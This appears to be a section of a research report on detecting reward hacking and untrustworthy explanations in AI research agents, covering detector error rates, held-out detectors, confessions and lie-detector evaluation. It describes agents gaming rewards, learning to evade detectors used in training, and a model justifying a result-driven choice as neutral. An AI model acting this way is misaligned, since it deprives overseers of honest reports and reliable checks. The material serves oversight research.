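Some projects contain no such behavior. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers examined all the code and model calls behind two agent-written papers and found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results. A disappointing result can also be a convenient place to stop, though, and some collaborators objected that settling on a negative result too early is similar to reward hacking.

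A second test can remove most of a detector's false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates examines the 650 flagged sessions, it will flag 128 of the 160 real cases and about 25 of the 490 innocent ones, so 84 percent of the sessions still flagged will be real cases. These figures assume that the two detectors make independent mistakes. Two AI judges that read the same log may well make the same mistakes, so a hidden test or a rerun is a better second check. Investigators should also examine whole sessions, because the first visible sign can come late. In 51 sessions where Huang and colleagues could find the first visible sign of reward hacking, it came a median of 71 percent of the way through.

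### When the detector becomes a target

A detector is itself a measure, so it can lose its value once rewards depend on it. Suppose an agent tampers in 100 sessions, in an obvious way in 80 and a subtle way in 20, and the detector catches only the obvious tampering. If developers penalize every alarm during training, the agent will stop the obvious tampering, but the subtle tampering will still earn rewards. The alarms will stop while at least 20 cases remain, and there may be more if the agent switches methods.

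Roger and colleagues used fixed examples and didn't test agents that had a reason to evade detection. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, agents instructed to evade review succeeded more often when they received detailed feedback. Keenan and colleagues' method worked on models that hid from detectors of internal activity, but this doesn't show that it would still work on models trained to defeat it.

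Developers can keep at least one detector out of training and use it only to measure the result. If it keeps raising alarms after the training detector stops, the agent has probably learned to evade the training detector. The reserved detector becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose between versions of a model, because that choice also rewards evasion. Confessions have the same weakness. They depend on a promise not to penalize admissions, and a developer who starts training against what the model admits will teach it to admit less.

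Another approach is to fix the reward before training so that the model doesn't learn to bluff. A reward that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance always favors guessing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to check, before training, whether a reward will lead a model to make claims it can't support, and a training schedule that avoids this. The experiments covered only small models on a synthetic task, a coding task and school mathematics.

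### What an agent's reasons can show

While comparing outcomes in the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna called the comparison a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then chose the outcome with the clearest estimate, and the reruns showed that its choice depended on the results. Luna may have been sincere, as most of the cold-water students who denied changing their times probably were.

A model can also give a false explanation when it isn't hiding a motive. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the answers of 19 models while the models were writing them. After the alteration, the text was harder for every model to predict, so the change had an effect inside the models. Yet almost none reported that someone had tampered with the answer. Models that mentioned something odd attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

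To show that an explanation is a lie, an investigator has to establish what the model believed. The UK AI Security Institute found that many of the models researchers had trained as examples of lying couldn't be shown to believe the opposite of what they said. It built 13 new models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and carried over to other tasks, and used them to evaluate lie detectors. Biased reasoning is harder to catch this way, because the agent may believe its own explanation.

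Investigators can still use an agent's stated reasons to predict what it will do in other cases, then check whether it does. An agent that says it skipped a report because of the price should read the report when it is free, as the models in Tafveez's benchmark usually did. An agent that says it reran a failed check because the failure was surprising should be just as ready to rerun a surprising pass.
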